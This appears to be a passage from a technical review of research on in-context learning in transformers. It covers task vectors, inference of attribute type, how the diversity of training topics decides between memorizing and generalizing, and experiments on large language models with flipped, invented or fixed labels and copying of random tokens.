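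Their results also suggest that the construction is too simple for large models. Summing the average outputs of those heads gives a vector that represents the task, and adding it to an unrelated prompt often makes the model perform the task. A vector built to favour the same 100 output words worked poorly, so the heads must do more than raise the probability of every country name. The original vector also had almost no effect when added in the last layers, which suggests that later layers must process it further. A model with one attention layer has no later layers to do this.

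### When one example does not identify the type

In Vasudeva and colleagues' data, no value belongs to more than one type, so a single example is enough to identify the type. Huang, Nichani and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers*, point out that this makes inference easier, and study a version in which types share their values. In their illustration, the model has stored six facts:

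| Person | Born in | Worked in |
|---|---|---|
| Jack | Boston | New York |
| Alice | New York | Boston |
| Bob | Chicago | San Francisco |

After "Jack => Boston, Alice => New York, Bob =>", the answer should be "Chicago". A relation head that attended only to the values would get two cities, which fit both columns. Attending equally to both names and both cities would not help either, because the first two facts about work involve the same people and cities. The model has to use information about which city goes with which person.

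Huang and colleagues analysed a one-layer transformer whose facts are stored in a separate, fixed component. If v₁ to v₄ are the attention weights on Jack, Boston, Alice and New York, the correct relation's lead over the reversed one is proportional to:

(v₁ − v₃) × (v₂ − v₄)

With equal weights the lead is zero. Training first brings the model to this point, where neither relation leads, and a small random disturbance then pushes it towards one pair. It ends up weighting the two tokens within each pair equally, but one pair more than the other. With weights of 0.35, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.15, for example, the product is 0.04, and "born in" wins.

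In their experiments, eight fine-tuning sequences were often enough for high accuracy, but the training was unusually informative. Each sequence came with the name of the correct relation, which the model learned to output before giving the answer. Without that step, this model could not have exceeded an accuracy of one third. Vasudeva and colleagues' model was never given the name of the type, and its fine-tuning used about 128,000 sequences.

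### Representations of the attribute type

Vasudeva and colleagues looked for a representation of the attribute type inside the two-layer transformer. They recorded the output of the second layer's attention at the last token of many prompts. After fine-tuning, these vectors were similar for prompts about the same type and dissimilar otherwise. The vectors therefore vary mainly along a few directions that encode the type. The first layer showed no such grouping.

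The grouping became clearer with more examples, then levelled off, and the in-context curve did the same. This fits the idea that the examples work by identifying the type, though the two curves could rise together for other reasons. A further test gives causal evidence. The vectors for each type were averaged, and a prompt's vector was replaced with a blend of the average for its own type and the average for another. As the share of the other type grew, the model's answer moved towards that type, for example from the Parthenon's country towards its year.

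The original training text influenced these representations even though the prompts contained none of its cues. When the transition tables for the eight types were more distinct, the groups were tighter after fine-tuning and a smaller share of the other type's vector was enough to change the answer, but accuracy was about the same.

### Limits of the small models

The two-layer transformer with single heads is very small, but it succeeded after fine-tuning, which shows that it can represent a solution. It is less clear whether a larger network would have found one without fine-tuning. As in Wibisono and Wang's corpus, the training loss does not determine how a network responds to such prompts, so networks of different sizes could respond differently. Arora and colleagues' one-layer and two-layer transformers failed to learn in context on GINC, while deeper ones succeeded. Vasudeva and colleagues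 did not test deeper networks.

Perfect recall doesn't guarantee successful fine-tuning. In one experiment, one-layer models were trained on either 256 or 2,048 subjects, then fine-tuned on 32 of them. Both recalled the facts perfectly in the training format and completed prompts about the 32 subjects perfectly. On the remaining subjects, the model trained on 2,048 did worse, and its heads had matched the construction less closely before fine-tuning. It had apparently stored the facts in a form that was harder to retrieve with a new kind of prompt.

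This seems to conflict with their result for the two-layer model, where more subjects in the original training led to better accuracy after fine-tuning, but the amount of fine-tuning may explain the difference. By default they fine-tuned on half of the subjects. If they did so for the two-layer model, more subjects in the original training also meant more in the fine-tuning. By contrast, fine-tuning on 32 of 2,048 subjects covered less than 2% of them.

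The facts that a large pretrained model can recall differ in a similar way. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) calls a fact "active" if a model can build on it when learning something new, and "inert" if the model can only recall it. In the experiments, models were fine-tuned on new labels derived from facts they could already recall, then tested on other subjects. The labels generalized better when the original facts could be read from the model's internal state with a linear formula.

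### Does natural text supply the missing training?

Vasudeva and colleagues' training text never gives the same type of fact about several subjects in a row, but natural text often does, in tables of capitals, lists of prizewinners and the parallel phrases that Chen and colleagues studied. A model trained on a mixture of descriptions and lists might learn to use both kinds of cue from the start. Vasudeva and colleagues leave this question for future work.

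For common facts, training on natural text seems to be enough for a model to learn to retrieve them when the prompt contains examples. *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (2023) reports that GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, named the right capital for 19% of countries without examples and 80% with them. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tracked 91 simple tasks, including naming countries' capitals and currencies, through the pretraining of models with 0.4 to 13 billion weights. The models learned tasks that require simple knowledge of the world well after they learned to copy, and the order in which tasks emerged was broadly similar across models. The tests used examples in the prompt, so they don't show whether a model that failed early in pretraining lacked the fact or couldn't retrieve it.

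The variety of the training text may matter as much as its amount. Part 3.1 of *Physics of Language Models* (2023) trained models on invented biographies, then fine-tuned them on questions about half of the people. With one fixed biography per person, the models predicted the biographies with over 99% accuracy but could answer almost no questions about the other half. In Part 3.2 (2023), accuracy on such questions was 9.7% with a single biography per person and 96.6% with five that differed in wording and sentence order.

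Unlike the model trained on fixed biographies, Vasudeva and colleagues' model did generalize from half of the subjects to the rest. Their success with fine-tuning may depend on their corpus, which resembles the varied biographies because their program changed the order of the facts and generated new connecting text every time it stated one.

Mixing the two kinds of text during training also helps. In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (2025), models with 20 to 210 million weights were trained on biographies and questions together and reached about 80% accuracy on unseen questions about facts in the biographies. But these questions named the requested attribute, so the models did not have to infer it from examples.

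A model pretrained on natural text can still fail to retrieve newly learned facts. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) taught one such model, the small Pythia-410M, the capitals of invented countries in two stages. In the first stage, one copy learned 1,000 facts only from statements ("The capital of A is B."), while another learned the same facts from five forms, including questions and commands. In the second stage, both copies learned 1,000 new facts, all from statements.

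| First stage | New facts after "The capital of X is" | New facts after "- Capital of X:" |
|---|---|---|
| Statements only | 99.5% | 0.0% |
| Five forms | 99.7% | 97.7% |
| Five forms' key-value lines, with wrong capitals | Not given | 63.9% |
| Currencies instead of capitals | Not given | 90.0% |

Neither copy was trained on the form in the last column during either stage. With four times as much training on the new facts, the score stayed at 0.0%, but rewriting the request to end in "is" raised it to 94.8%. The model had therefore stored the facts but could not retrieve them when the request ended in a colon. The last two rows show that it could learn how to respond to a colon from wrong answers or from a different kind of fact.

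These requests name the capital explicitly, so they test retrieval but not inference from examples. The results still show that a model can store a fact, fail completely when asked for it in one form, and become able to retrieve it after training on other facts. The statement-only copy was trained only on statements in both stages, which may have weakened whatever Pythia had learned about other forms from natural text. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a larger and newer model, already retrieved 60.3% of the facts in the form on which Pythia scored zero.

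## Whether a model can learn a topic that was not in its training data

In the two-topic corpus, "d" rarely follows "a", so an ideal Bayesian predictor would never learn to predict "a d a d", no matter how often a prompt repeated it. Researchers disagree about whether trained transformers have the same limit. Some think the examples in a prompt only select among topics the model learned in training. Others think a model trained on enough different topics learns a general procedure, such as counting transitions, that also works on new topics.

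The two sides often mean different things by a new topic. Suppose every training topic is a transition table filled with random probabilities. A new topic could be another random table, which was not in the training data but is of the same kind as the many tables that were. It could also be a rule that no transition table can express, such as one where each token depends on the token two places back.

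Some of the conflicting results described earlier differ in whether the test used new draws or a new kind of pattern. Bratulić and colleagues tested their networks on new image classes, and the networks classified them. Wibisono and Wang changed the pattern from "a b a" to "a b b", and their transformers failed.

### Selecting among trained functions

Much of the evidence for selection comes from regression. Each example in the prompt pairs an input x with its value f(x), and the model has to predict f(x) for a new x. The function f corresponds to the topic.

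Yadlowsky and colleagues made an early case for selection in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models* (2023). They trained transformers on several kinds of function. The transformers predicted almost as well as the best predictor for whichever of those kinds a prompt contained, but performed poorly on functions unlike any in training. Wang, Wang and colleagues cite this work in *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?* (2025) and examine what a transformer does with an unfamiliar function.

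They trained transformers with the GPT-2 design from scratch, each on one kind of function (linear functions, quadratic functions or small neural networks). Each input was a list of 20 random numbers. Every transformer had almost no error on new functions of the kind it was trained on. When the prompt contained enough examples of another kind, the transformer's error approached that of a conventional model of the kind it was trained on, fitted to the same examples. A transformer trained on linear functions, for instance, treated every function as linear and did about as well on quadratic ones as ordinary linear regression does. Like linear regression, it had high error when the prompt contained exactly 20 examples, the point at which a linear model has as many unknown coefficients as data points.

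A transformer trained on all three kinds of function selected among them. Wang and colleagues tested it on four other kinds, including cubic functions and square roots, and its error was close to that of whichever transformer trained on a single kind did best. They also analysed an ideal predictor trained on a mixture of linear tasks. As expected from Bayes' rule, it shifts weight towards training tasks that fit the prompt's examples with smaller error and those whose inputs resemble the prompt's.

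Another of their experiments combined a hidden rule with arbitrary labels. A linear rule gave each input a score, and the answer was a vector that stood for that score. A shift, shared by all the examples in a prompt, determined which vector stood for which score. Transformers trained with shifts between 100 and 2,000 handled new shifts of 3,000 to 3,100 better than those trained with shifts between 100 and 200. But the wider range of shifts did not help when the researchers changed the rule from linear to quadratic, so it had taught the models to use new labels but not to find new rules.

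### How many topics it takes

Raventós and colleagues provided the best-known evidence for general learning in *Pretraining Task Diversity and the Emergence of Non-Bayesian In-Context Learning for Regression* (2023). They trained transformers on a fixed set of linear functions and varied its size. With a small set, the transformer averaged over the functions in it, as an ideal Bayesian predictor would. Above a threshold size, it behaved like ridge regression, a standard method of fitting a linear function to data, and could therefore handle functions outside the set. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* reports that this took thousands of training functions for prompts with 16 or 64 examples, and that the test functions came from the same distribution as the training functions. The result therefore does not contradict the failures on quadratic functions.

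*Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (Park, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar threshold for token transitions. Each topic was a Markov chain, in which the next state depends only on the current one. The chains had ten states, which served as the tokens, so a 10-by-10 table of transition probabilities described each chain completely. The researchers generated between 4 and 2,048 random tables, trained two-layer transformers on 512-token sequences from them, and tested the models on new random tables.

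After 839 training steps, the error on new chains fell slowly as the number of training chains rose to 64, then dropped abruptly. Beyond that point, the model did almost as well on new chains as on the training chains.

A random table gives practically all of the 100 possible transitions some probability, so a large corpus from four chains contains the same transitions as one from 2,048 chains. But only a model trained on the 2,048-chain corpus learns to pick up a new chain from its prompt. Because the two corpora differ only in their number of topics, this comparison is better evidence than Xie and colleagues' random corpus that seeing every transition is not enough.

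The threshold depends on more than the data. The table includes a later experiment with almost the same set-up, from *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026).

| Experiment | States per chain | Numbers in each token's vector | Chains needed for a general solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | 10 | 64 | About 64 |
| Park and colleagues, wider network | 10 | 256 | About 1,024 |
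| Park and colleagues, simpler chains | 2 | 64 | More than 2,048 |
| Gibson and colleagues | 10 | 64 | About 94 |

The wider network needed 16 times as many chains. Park and colleagues suggest that it has more room to memorize tables and memorizes them sooner, before the general solution can take over. Chains with two states are easy to memorize because each table contains only two free probabilities.

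GINC has only five topics, so given these experiments, we would expect the failure on unseen topics seen there. The thresholds do not apply exactly to GINC, because a GINC model must also infer hidden states.

### One circuit for known chains and another for new ones

Gibson and colleagues also traced how the network makes its predictions. They replaced the signal along one internal connection at a time with its average value and measured how much the output changed. For new chains, the network used a statistical induction head, which counts the transitions in the prompt. For chains from its training data, it used a different circuit, which they call a task recognition head:

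1. The first attention layer copies the previous token to each position, and a feedforward block (a small network that works on one position at a time) turns each pair of neighbouring tokens into a vector.
2. The second attention layer averages these vectors over the whole sequence. The average is a summary, or task vector, that identifies the chain.
3. A second feedforward block combines the summary with the current token and produces the stored probabilities for that token in that chain.

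To test this account, the researchers took the summary from a sequence generated by one chain and inserted it while the network was reading a sequence from another chain. The network then predicted according to the first chain's table. As the selection view describes, this circuit uses the prompt to identify a known topic and retrieves what the weights contain about it.

But the same circuit can also handle new chains. In a simplified model without an induction head, the summary could support general predictions if it held about 100 numbers or more, enough for a whole 10-by-10 table, and if the training data contained enough chains. So finding a task vector in a network does not by itself show that the network only selects among known topics.

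Near the threshold of 94 chains, networks trained on the same data reached different solutions depending on their random starting weights. Some developed an induction head and others never did, with few cases in between. Gibson and colleagues explain this as a race between forming an induction head and memorizing the chains. The induction head takes about the same time to form regardless of the number of chains, while memorizing takes longer when there are more of them. Two interventions support this explanation. Slowing the rate at which the first layer learned to attend to the previous token roughly doubled the threshold. Giving the network a label for the chain that generated each sequence, which made memorizing faster, raised the threshold tenfold.

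They also estimate a second threshold, at about 7,000 chains. Between the two thresholds, the network first learns the general solution and later replaces it with memorized tables. Above the second, it probably keeps the general solution, because it cannot store and retrieve so many tables. They extrapolated the 7,000 figure from how long the general solution lasted with fewer chains. A different method, based on the share of chains the network had memorized, gave about 5,000.

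### The add-one rule

Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, calculated how much data each solution needs in a simpler case, where each topic is a list of token probabilities. In their main example, there are 512 topics, and each gives a random probability to every token in a 32-token vocabulary. Each document consists of 128 tokens drawn independently from one topic. The order of the tokens carries no information, so a transition table would be no more useful than a count of tokens.

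A predictor that knew all 512 lists, which Cagnetta and Christensen call the specialized predictor, could use Bayes' rule to identify the document's topic. It would usually need about six tokens, because each token provides about one nat of evidence against a typical wrong topic and the natural logarithm of 512 is 6.2.

On a new topic, the best predictor would know only that topics are random lists. It would use the add-one estimator:

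P(next token is a) = (count of "a" + 1) ÷ (t + K)

Here t is the number of tokens so far and K is the size of the vocabulary. The formula works as if the document had begun with one extra copy of every token. It gives the average probability of "a" over all possible lists, weighted by how well each list fits the document so far. When K = 2, this is the rule for the evenly spaced coins.

Suppose that a document has reached 64 tokens, of which 15 are "b" and none are "c". The predictions are:

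P(b) = (15 + 1) ÷ (64 + 32) = 16/96 ≈ 0.167

P(c) = (0 + 1) ÷ (64 + 32) = 1/96 ≈ 0.010

Both started at 1/32, about 0.031. The estimate for "b" is still well below its observed frequency of 0.234, because 64 tokens provide little evidence about 32 separate probabilities. The estimator never gives a token a probability of zero, and it works the same way for training topics and new ones.

Park and colleagues use the corresponding rule for transitions, which adds one to the count of each transition and ten to the total for its first token. If a prompt repeated "a d" six times and ended with another "a", this rule would give "d" a probability of 7/16, or about 0.44. The ideal predictor for the two-topic corpus would leave it at 0.02.

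### Why the general solution comes first

The specialized predictor is better on the training topics, so it may seem odd that a network should learn anything else. Cagnetta and Christensen explain this by how much each solution requires a learner to estimate. When a learner fits a set of numbers to data, the error in those numbers raises its loss by roughly:

extra loss per token ≈ numbers to estimate ÷ (2 × training tokens)

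A learner must estimate 32 × 32 = 1,024 numbers to find the add-one estimator among all linear functions of the counts, regardless of the number of topics. The specialized predictor requires 31 free probabilities for each of 512 topics, or 15,872 numbers.

The add-one estimator becomes worth using once its extra loss is smaller than its advantage over giving every token the same probability. For documents of 128 tokens, that advantage is about 0.23 nats per token. The general solution should therefore appear after roughly 1,024 ÷ (2 × 0.23) ≈ 2,200 training tokens, or about 17 documents.

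Specialization should begin when the number of training tokens passes the number of topics times the vocabulary size. Here, that threshold is 16,384 tokens, or 128 documents. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, since 128 documents cannot include all 512 topics. A rough calculation from the same formulas suggests that the specialized predictor would start to outperform the add-one estimator at about 500 documents, or about one per topic.

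One-layer transformers trained on such data behaved as the theory predicts. As the corpus grew, the losses on training topics and new topics at first fell together, towards the loss of the add-one estimator. With still more documents, the loss on training topics kept falling, but the loss on new topics rose. The theoretical calculation used no constants fitted to the transformers' results.

The number of topics determines how long the general solution lasts. By the same theory, the general solution comes first only if the number of topics is much larger than K divided by twice the advantage, which is about 70 here. In a version with 64 tokens, a transformer trained on 32 topics matched the specialized predictor on those topics, but on new topics it did worse than assigning every token equal probability. A transformer trained on 8,192 topics matched the add-one estimator on both its training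 topics and new ones.

More documents from the same topics therefore push a network towards specialization, while more topics delay it. GINC has a large corpus and only five topics, both of which favour specialization.

### Memorizing and generalizing predictors in competition

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) describes the same competition under different names. Its memorizing predictor is the specialized one, which gives prior probability only to the training topics. Its generalizing predictor gives prior probability to every topic in the wider distribution from which the training topics came. Both apply Bayes' rule and differ only in this prior. A network that matches the generalizing predictor does not make the best predictions for its training data, which is why Raventós and colleagues called this kind of learning non-Bayesian.

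In three settings (lists of frequencies like those above, linear regression, and classification), transformers' predictions were close to a weighted average of the two predictors. Wurgaft and colleagues model the weights as follows:

log odds of memorizing = γ × N^(1−α) × loss advantage − complexity penalty

N is the amount of training. The loss advantage is how much better the memorizing predictor does on the training data. The complexity penalty reflects how much longer the memorizing predictor's full description would be. This is estimated by compressing the code and data for each predictor. The constants γ and α, and a third constant inside the penalty, come from fitting the model to some of the training runs.

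Early in training, N is small and the penalty dominates, so the network generalizes. As N grows, the loss advantage counts for more, and the network eventually switches to memorizing. Extra topics delay the switch in two ways: they add to what the network must memorize, and they make the two predictors' answers more alike, which shrinks the loss advantage. The amount of training before the switch is:

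N* = (complexity penalty ÷ (γ × loss advantage))^(1 ÷ (1−α))

If α were 0.5, for example, doubling the penalty and halving the advantage would make the switch take 16 times as long. Under the formula, the switch may never happen if the two predictors become practically identical.

With only three fitted constants, the model closely predicted the transformers' outputs, including in conditions left out of the fitting. In linear regression, it accounted for 97% of the variation on average. This fit does not prove that networks weigh loss against description length, and Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that their complexity measure is only a proxy for what transformers find difficult. Cagnetta and Christensen reach a similar conclusion without that measure by counting the numbers a learner has to estimate.

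Both papers cast doubt on the claim by Raventós and colleagues that, with enough topics, longer training only moves a transformer closer to the general solution. Wurgaft and colleagues found a slow drift towards memorizing even with many topics. Cagnetta and Christensen consider the loss of the general solution inevitable as the corpus grows, unless something limits the network or its training. The storage limit that Gibson and colleagues propose would be such a limit, so their second threshold is compatible with Cagnetta and Christensen's conclusion.

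The switch is hard to detect from the training loss, which improved steadily throughout Park and colleagues' experiment with 128 chains. The general solution appeared after about 600 steps and sharply reduced the error on both new and training chains. Later, the error rose again, but only on new chains. The researchers also described the model's predictions as a mixture of four simple algorithms. Each algorithm either retrieved training chains or estimated a new one, using either single-token counts or transitions. They fitted the mixture using only sequences from training chains, and it correctly predicted when performance on new chains would rise and fall.

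### How far a new topic is from the training topics

In all these experiments with Markov chains and frequency lists, the new topics came from the same distribution as the training topics. In practice, a prompt may come from a low-probability part of that distribution, or from outside it. Three groups have tried to measure how much a topic's distance from the training topics matters.

Song, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Quantifying How Pre-Training and Context Benefit In-Context Learning*, relate the number of examples to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between topics. One of their conditions for a correct prediction is:

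n > 9σ² ÷ KL²

Here n is the number of examples, KL is how strongly an average example favours the prompt topic over a rival topic, and σ² limits how much that evidence varies between examples. If σ is 1, the prompt needs more than 36 examples when KL is 0.5 nats and more than 9 when KL is 1 nat. A similar condition applies to the number of training sequences, and another applies to the numbers of examples and training sequences together. When all the conditions hold, the predictor's top choice is very likely to be the best answer under the prompt topic, but the conditions do not give a formula for accuracy.

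The theorem also requires the prompt topic to be closer to the training topics, on average, than any other topic. At most one topic can meet this requirement for a given set of training data, and the guarantee is of little use for a topic that is unusual relative to that data.

Song and colleagues tested the general idea by fine-tuning GPT-2 on other classification tasks before giving it prompts about hate speech in tweets. Its accuracy was 62% after fine-tuning on one similar task and 59% after one dissimilar task. With a larger version of GPT-2 and a set of film reviews, accuracy was 95.7% after two similar tasks and 84.7% after two dissimilar ones. The researchers measured similarity by the angle between vectors representing the tasks, so these results don't test the formula with the KL divergence.

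Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, derived an exact formula for the error of a simplified attention layer on linear regression. In their set-up, the coefficients of the training functions vary more in some directions than in others. As a first approximation to their measure of mismatch, they suggest dividing the variance of the test functions in each direction by the variance of the training functions, then averaging over the directions. (This assumes that both sets of functions vary along the same directions.) Suppose there are two directions, with training variances of 1.5 and 0.5:

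| Test functions | Variance in direction 1 | Variance in direction 2 | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same distribution as in training | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| Only direction 1 | 2.0 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Only direction 2 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.00 |

Test functions that vary only in the direction most common in training have a lower mismatch than a new sample from the training distribution. The full measure also depends on the number of distinct training functions, the length of the prompt and the noise in the data.

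In simulations with 120 directions, adding more distinct training functions steadily reduced the error on test functions like those in training, but could increase it on test functions in directions that were rare in training. Topic diversity therefore does not always help, even within a single family of functions. Letey and colleagues found that the measure also predicted how well ordinary transformers performed linear regression. They did not apply it to other kinds of functions, for which it would have no obvious meaning.

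*How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* considers whether training on more extreme topics would help. A heavy-tailed distribution produces values far from the centre more often than a normal distribution with the same variance. The paper's bound on the error in identifying the prompt topic, θ*, is roughly proportional to:

log(1 ÷ probability of θ* in training) ÷ number of examples

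For a topic ten standard deviations from the centre, the logarithm is about 50 under a normal distribution, ignoring small constants. Under Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails, it is about 4 × log 10, or 9.2. A model trained on the normal distribution would therefore need about five times as many examples for the same guarantee as one trained on the t-distribution.

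A model trained on a heavy-tailed distribution needs more training topics to generalize reliably, because a small sample of topics represents the extremes poorly. Experiments on linear regression were consistent with this. With unlimited training functions, transformers trained on the normal distribution did best on test functions near the centre, while those trained on heavy-tailed distributions did best far from it. With few training functions, the advantage of heavy tails disappeared.

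All of these test functions were linear, even those far from the centre. The paper's analysis shows that if a topic has zero probability under the training distribution, the error may not fall to zero, however many examples the prompt contains. Quadratic functions have zero probability when the training data contains only linear ones, and in Wang and colleagues' experiments, a transformer trained on such data did no better on a quadratic function than fitting a linear function to it.

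## Whether large language models fail in the same way

Most of the evidence for the three explanations comes from small transformers trained on artificial data. Large language models show similar symptoms, such as answers that barely depend on the examples, but the causes are harder to establish, partly because few developers publish their training data. The newest models in the experiments below, Gemma-4 and Qwen3.5, date from 2026 and have public weights. None of the experiments includes the strongest closed models of late 2026, so it is unclear how far the results apply to them.

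### Training on one kind of text

Shin, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effect of Pretraining Corpora on In-context Learning*, ran experiments similar to the GINC ablations on real text. They used the corpus of HyperCLOVA, a Korean counterpart to GPT-3, and trained separate models with 1.3 billion parameters on individual parts of the corpus and on combinations of those parts. The prompts contained 70 examples when the task was judging film reviews or sorting headlines by subject, and four when it was answering questions about a Wikipedia passage.

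| Training text | Tokens (billions) | Film reviews (accuracy) | Reading questions (exact match) | Headlines (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole corpus | 150 | 84.6 | 56.2 | 59.6 |
| Blogs | 150 | 83.5 | 50.7 | 60.7 |
| Community site | 82.5 | 57.8 | 3.1 | 11.0 |
| News | 73.1 | 50.7 | 0.1 | 14.4 |
| Question-and-answer site | 27.0 | 54.7 | 4.9 | 9.2 |
| Encyclopedias | 1.7 | 53.8 | 0.7 | 28.0 |
| Question-and-answer site + encyclopedias | 28.7 | 59.2 | 42.1 | 42.8 |
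| Community site + question-and-answer site | 109.5 | 76.4 | 38.5 | 57.0 |
| Community site + news | 150 | 54.2 | 9.0 | 8.2 |

The F1 score falls when a model misses items that belong to a subject or wrongly assigns items to it. Always giving the most common answer would score 50.4 on reviews and 8.3 on headlines, so several of these models learned almost nothing from their prompts. Training on two corpora together could work even when training on each alone had failed, but combining the community site with news still failed.

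The amount of text does not explain this pattern. A model trained on a random 6 billion tokens from the whole corpus scored 74.7, 36.7 and 30.2 on the three tasks, far higher than the model trained on 150 billion tokens from the community site and news. Familiarity with the subject was not enough either. The news model scored 48.0 on headlines without examples and only 14.4 with 70 examples. When Shin and colleagues fine-tuned some of the models on the tasks, scores differed much less between corpora, so the weaker models were mainly bad at using examples.

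All three explanations could account for these results. The weaker corpora may have contained too few topics, and some combinations may have contained enough. The question-and-answer site may have had more repeated templates than the news. Or it may have taught the model a question format that let it use what it had learned from the encyclopedias. Shin and colleagues knew the source of every document but did not measure topics or templates, so they could not distinguish between these explanations. Chen and colleagues later tested the role of templates directly by removing parallel phrases from real text.

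### Random, flipped and invented labels

Another early experiment changed the prompts but not the training. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested six models, from a version of GPT-2 with 774 million weights to GPT-3, on up to 26 datasets. Prompts usually had 16 examples. Replacing the correct labels in these examples with random ones lowered performance by only 0 to 5 percentage points.

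Other changes lowered performance more. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences lowered it by 3 to 16 points in three of four set-ups. Using random English words as labels lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label from the text.

This fits the theorem by Wies and colleagues, in which examples with wrong labels can still identify a topic that the model already has.

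But random labels are a weak test, because they remove evidence for the correct pairing of texts and labels without providing evidence for a different one. Some of the models also scored close to chance on many classification datasets even with correct labels, so their accuracy could not fall much. When every label was wrong, the classification score of GPT-J (2021) fell by nearly 10%.

In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei, Wei and colleagues (2023) labelled every positive review in the prompt "negative" and every negative review "positive". They scored the answers against the normal labels, so a model that followed the examples would score below 50%, and one that ignored them would keep its usual accuracy. The GPT-3 models fell to about chance but not clearly below it. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 (2022) fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, and the lowest score among Google's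 PaLM models (2022) was 31%.

When the labels were replaced with "foo" and "bar", small models lost much of their accuracy and large ones lost little. On RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM's accuracy was close to chance with 8 billion and 62 billion weights but well above it with 540 billion.

The weights cannot encode that "foo" means a negative review in this prompt, so large models must do more than select a familiar pairing. But their training data may have contained many documents that define their own labels, such as tables with a key or programs with arbitrary variable names. A new pairing would then resemble a new random table in the Markov chain experiments, because the model would not have seen it before but would have seen others of its kind. Without access to the corpus, nobody can say how common such documents were.

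Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, traced how three models handle such labels. The models, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, have three to four billion weights and had received no instruction tuning (training to follow instructions). The task was to classify sentences, and the mechanism has three main steps:

1. Heads in the middle layers copy the class of each example sentence, such as "complaint", to the position of its label.
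2. At the end of the prompt, heads in the upper layers search for label positions whose stored class matches the class of the new sentence.
3. They copy the labels at those positions towards the output.

This is an induction head that matches classes instead of tokens, close to what Olsson and colleagues suspected in larger models. In prompts with six examples, Gao and Gao replaced one sentence with a sentence of the other class but kept the original label. The log odds of the correct answer fell by 2.87 nats. As a control, they replaced the sentence with another of the same class, which changed the log odds by only 0.08 nats.

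The mechanism also depends on an early signal that some label has occurred twice. Without that signal, the searching heads attend mostly to the start of the prompt and don't favour any label. A prompt with only one example per class might therefore fail even in a model with all the necessary parts, for a reason unrelated to topics.

Gao and Gao found the same types of component in Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 8 billion weights. The tendency to follow flipped labels rose with model size, so the change that Wei and colleagues saw only in much larger models can begin in smaller ones. These results are good evidence that the circuits behind the second explanation exist in pretrained language models, at least for classifying sentences into two groups.

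Labels can also mislead a model when they are all the same. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) tested six models with 0.8 to 8 billion weights. Each prompt contained eight examples labelled "cat", followed by the description of a dog. Accuracy was 12% or less, compared with 51% to 86% when the labels were balanced. Qwen3-8B scored 86% with balanced labels, 42% with seven "cat" labels and 0% with eight.

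An ideal Bayesian predictor could behave like this, because a task whose answer is always "cat" explains eight identical labels very well. Liu bases the case against the Bayesian account on another test, which drew its labels from five short words such as "foo", "vex" and "orb". Four models assigned these words 42% to 67% of the probability and "dog" less than 0.2%. Liu argues that a Bayesian learner would treat such varied nonsense as uninformative.

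That does not follow, because if the training data contained many documents in which one position takes only a few values, an ideal predictor would expect one of those values again. The result still limits how Min and colleagues' finding can be interpreted, since their random labels came from the correct set of options.

Liu also decoded the intermediate layers of Llama-3.2-1B into words. After the eight "cat" examples, layers 9 to 11 favoured the correct animal almost every time, but accuracy fell to zero by layer 14. The model had identified the dog, and later layers replaced the answer with the label from the examples. Missing knowledge or a missing topic would not explain this replacement.

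### Patterns made of random tokens

Repeated strings of random tokens test copying more directly, because the training data is very unlikely to have contained them. In *Illusion or Algorithm?* (2025), Niu, Dutta and colleagues ran this test on the Pythia models (2023), which have 14 million to 12 billion weights. Each prompt contained a random string, some unrelated tokens, and then the same string without its last token. Models with at least 410 million weights supplied the missing token 93% to 100% of the time. The model with 70 million weights did so at most 7% of the time.

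Training on ordinary text evidently gave large language models a general ability to copy. The ideal predictor for the two-topic corpus, by contrast, would never learn to predict "d" after "a", however often the prompt repeated "a d". Web text contains so much repetition that even an ideal predictor trained on it would probably predict that a long string, when it recurs, will continue as it did before.

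The models copied rarer tokens less accurately. A tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, usually gives common strings lower numbers, so Niu and colleagues used these numbers as a rough measure of rarity. In the largest Pythia model, the correlation between a token's number and accuracy was −0.76. The accuracy gap between common and rare tokens narrowed early in training and levelled off after about 20,000 of the 143,000 steps. The gap was about the same size in all the models that could copy.

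The Pythia models have the induction circuit, but how well it works seems to depend partly on which tokens it has to match, although Olsson and colleagues described induction heads as working for any pair of tokens. One likely reason is that training adjusts the vectors of rare tokens less often, which would make matches less exact. This reason differs from all three explanations, because the pattern, the prompt's layout and the circuit are the same for common and rare tokens.

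The evidence on rarity is indirect, though, because Niu and colleagues considered it impractical to count the tokens in Pythia's public training data. Complete words also did better than tokens from every number range, including the lowest, so whether a token is a complete word or a fragment may matter as well as its frequency.

A small change to the task caused a much larger failure. Each example now consisted of four random tokens followed by a copy of one of them, always from the same position. The largest Pythia model scored 77.8% when the rule was to copy the first token and 90.1% for the last, but only 22.4% for the second, below the 25% expected from choosing one of the four at random. Llama-3.1-8B (2024) reached 40.0% on the second token.

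The examples made the rule almost unambiguous, so the most likely cause is a missing or weak circuit for selecting tokens by position. An ordinary induction head would not help, because it matches tokens and ignores how far they are from the start of an example. Counting positions may rarely help predict natural text, but Niu and colleagues did not search the corpus to check.

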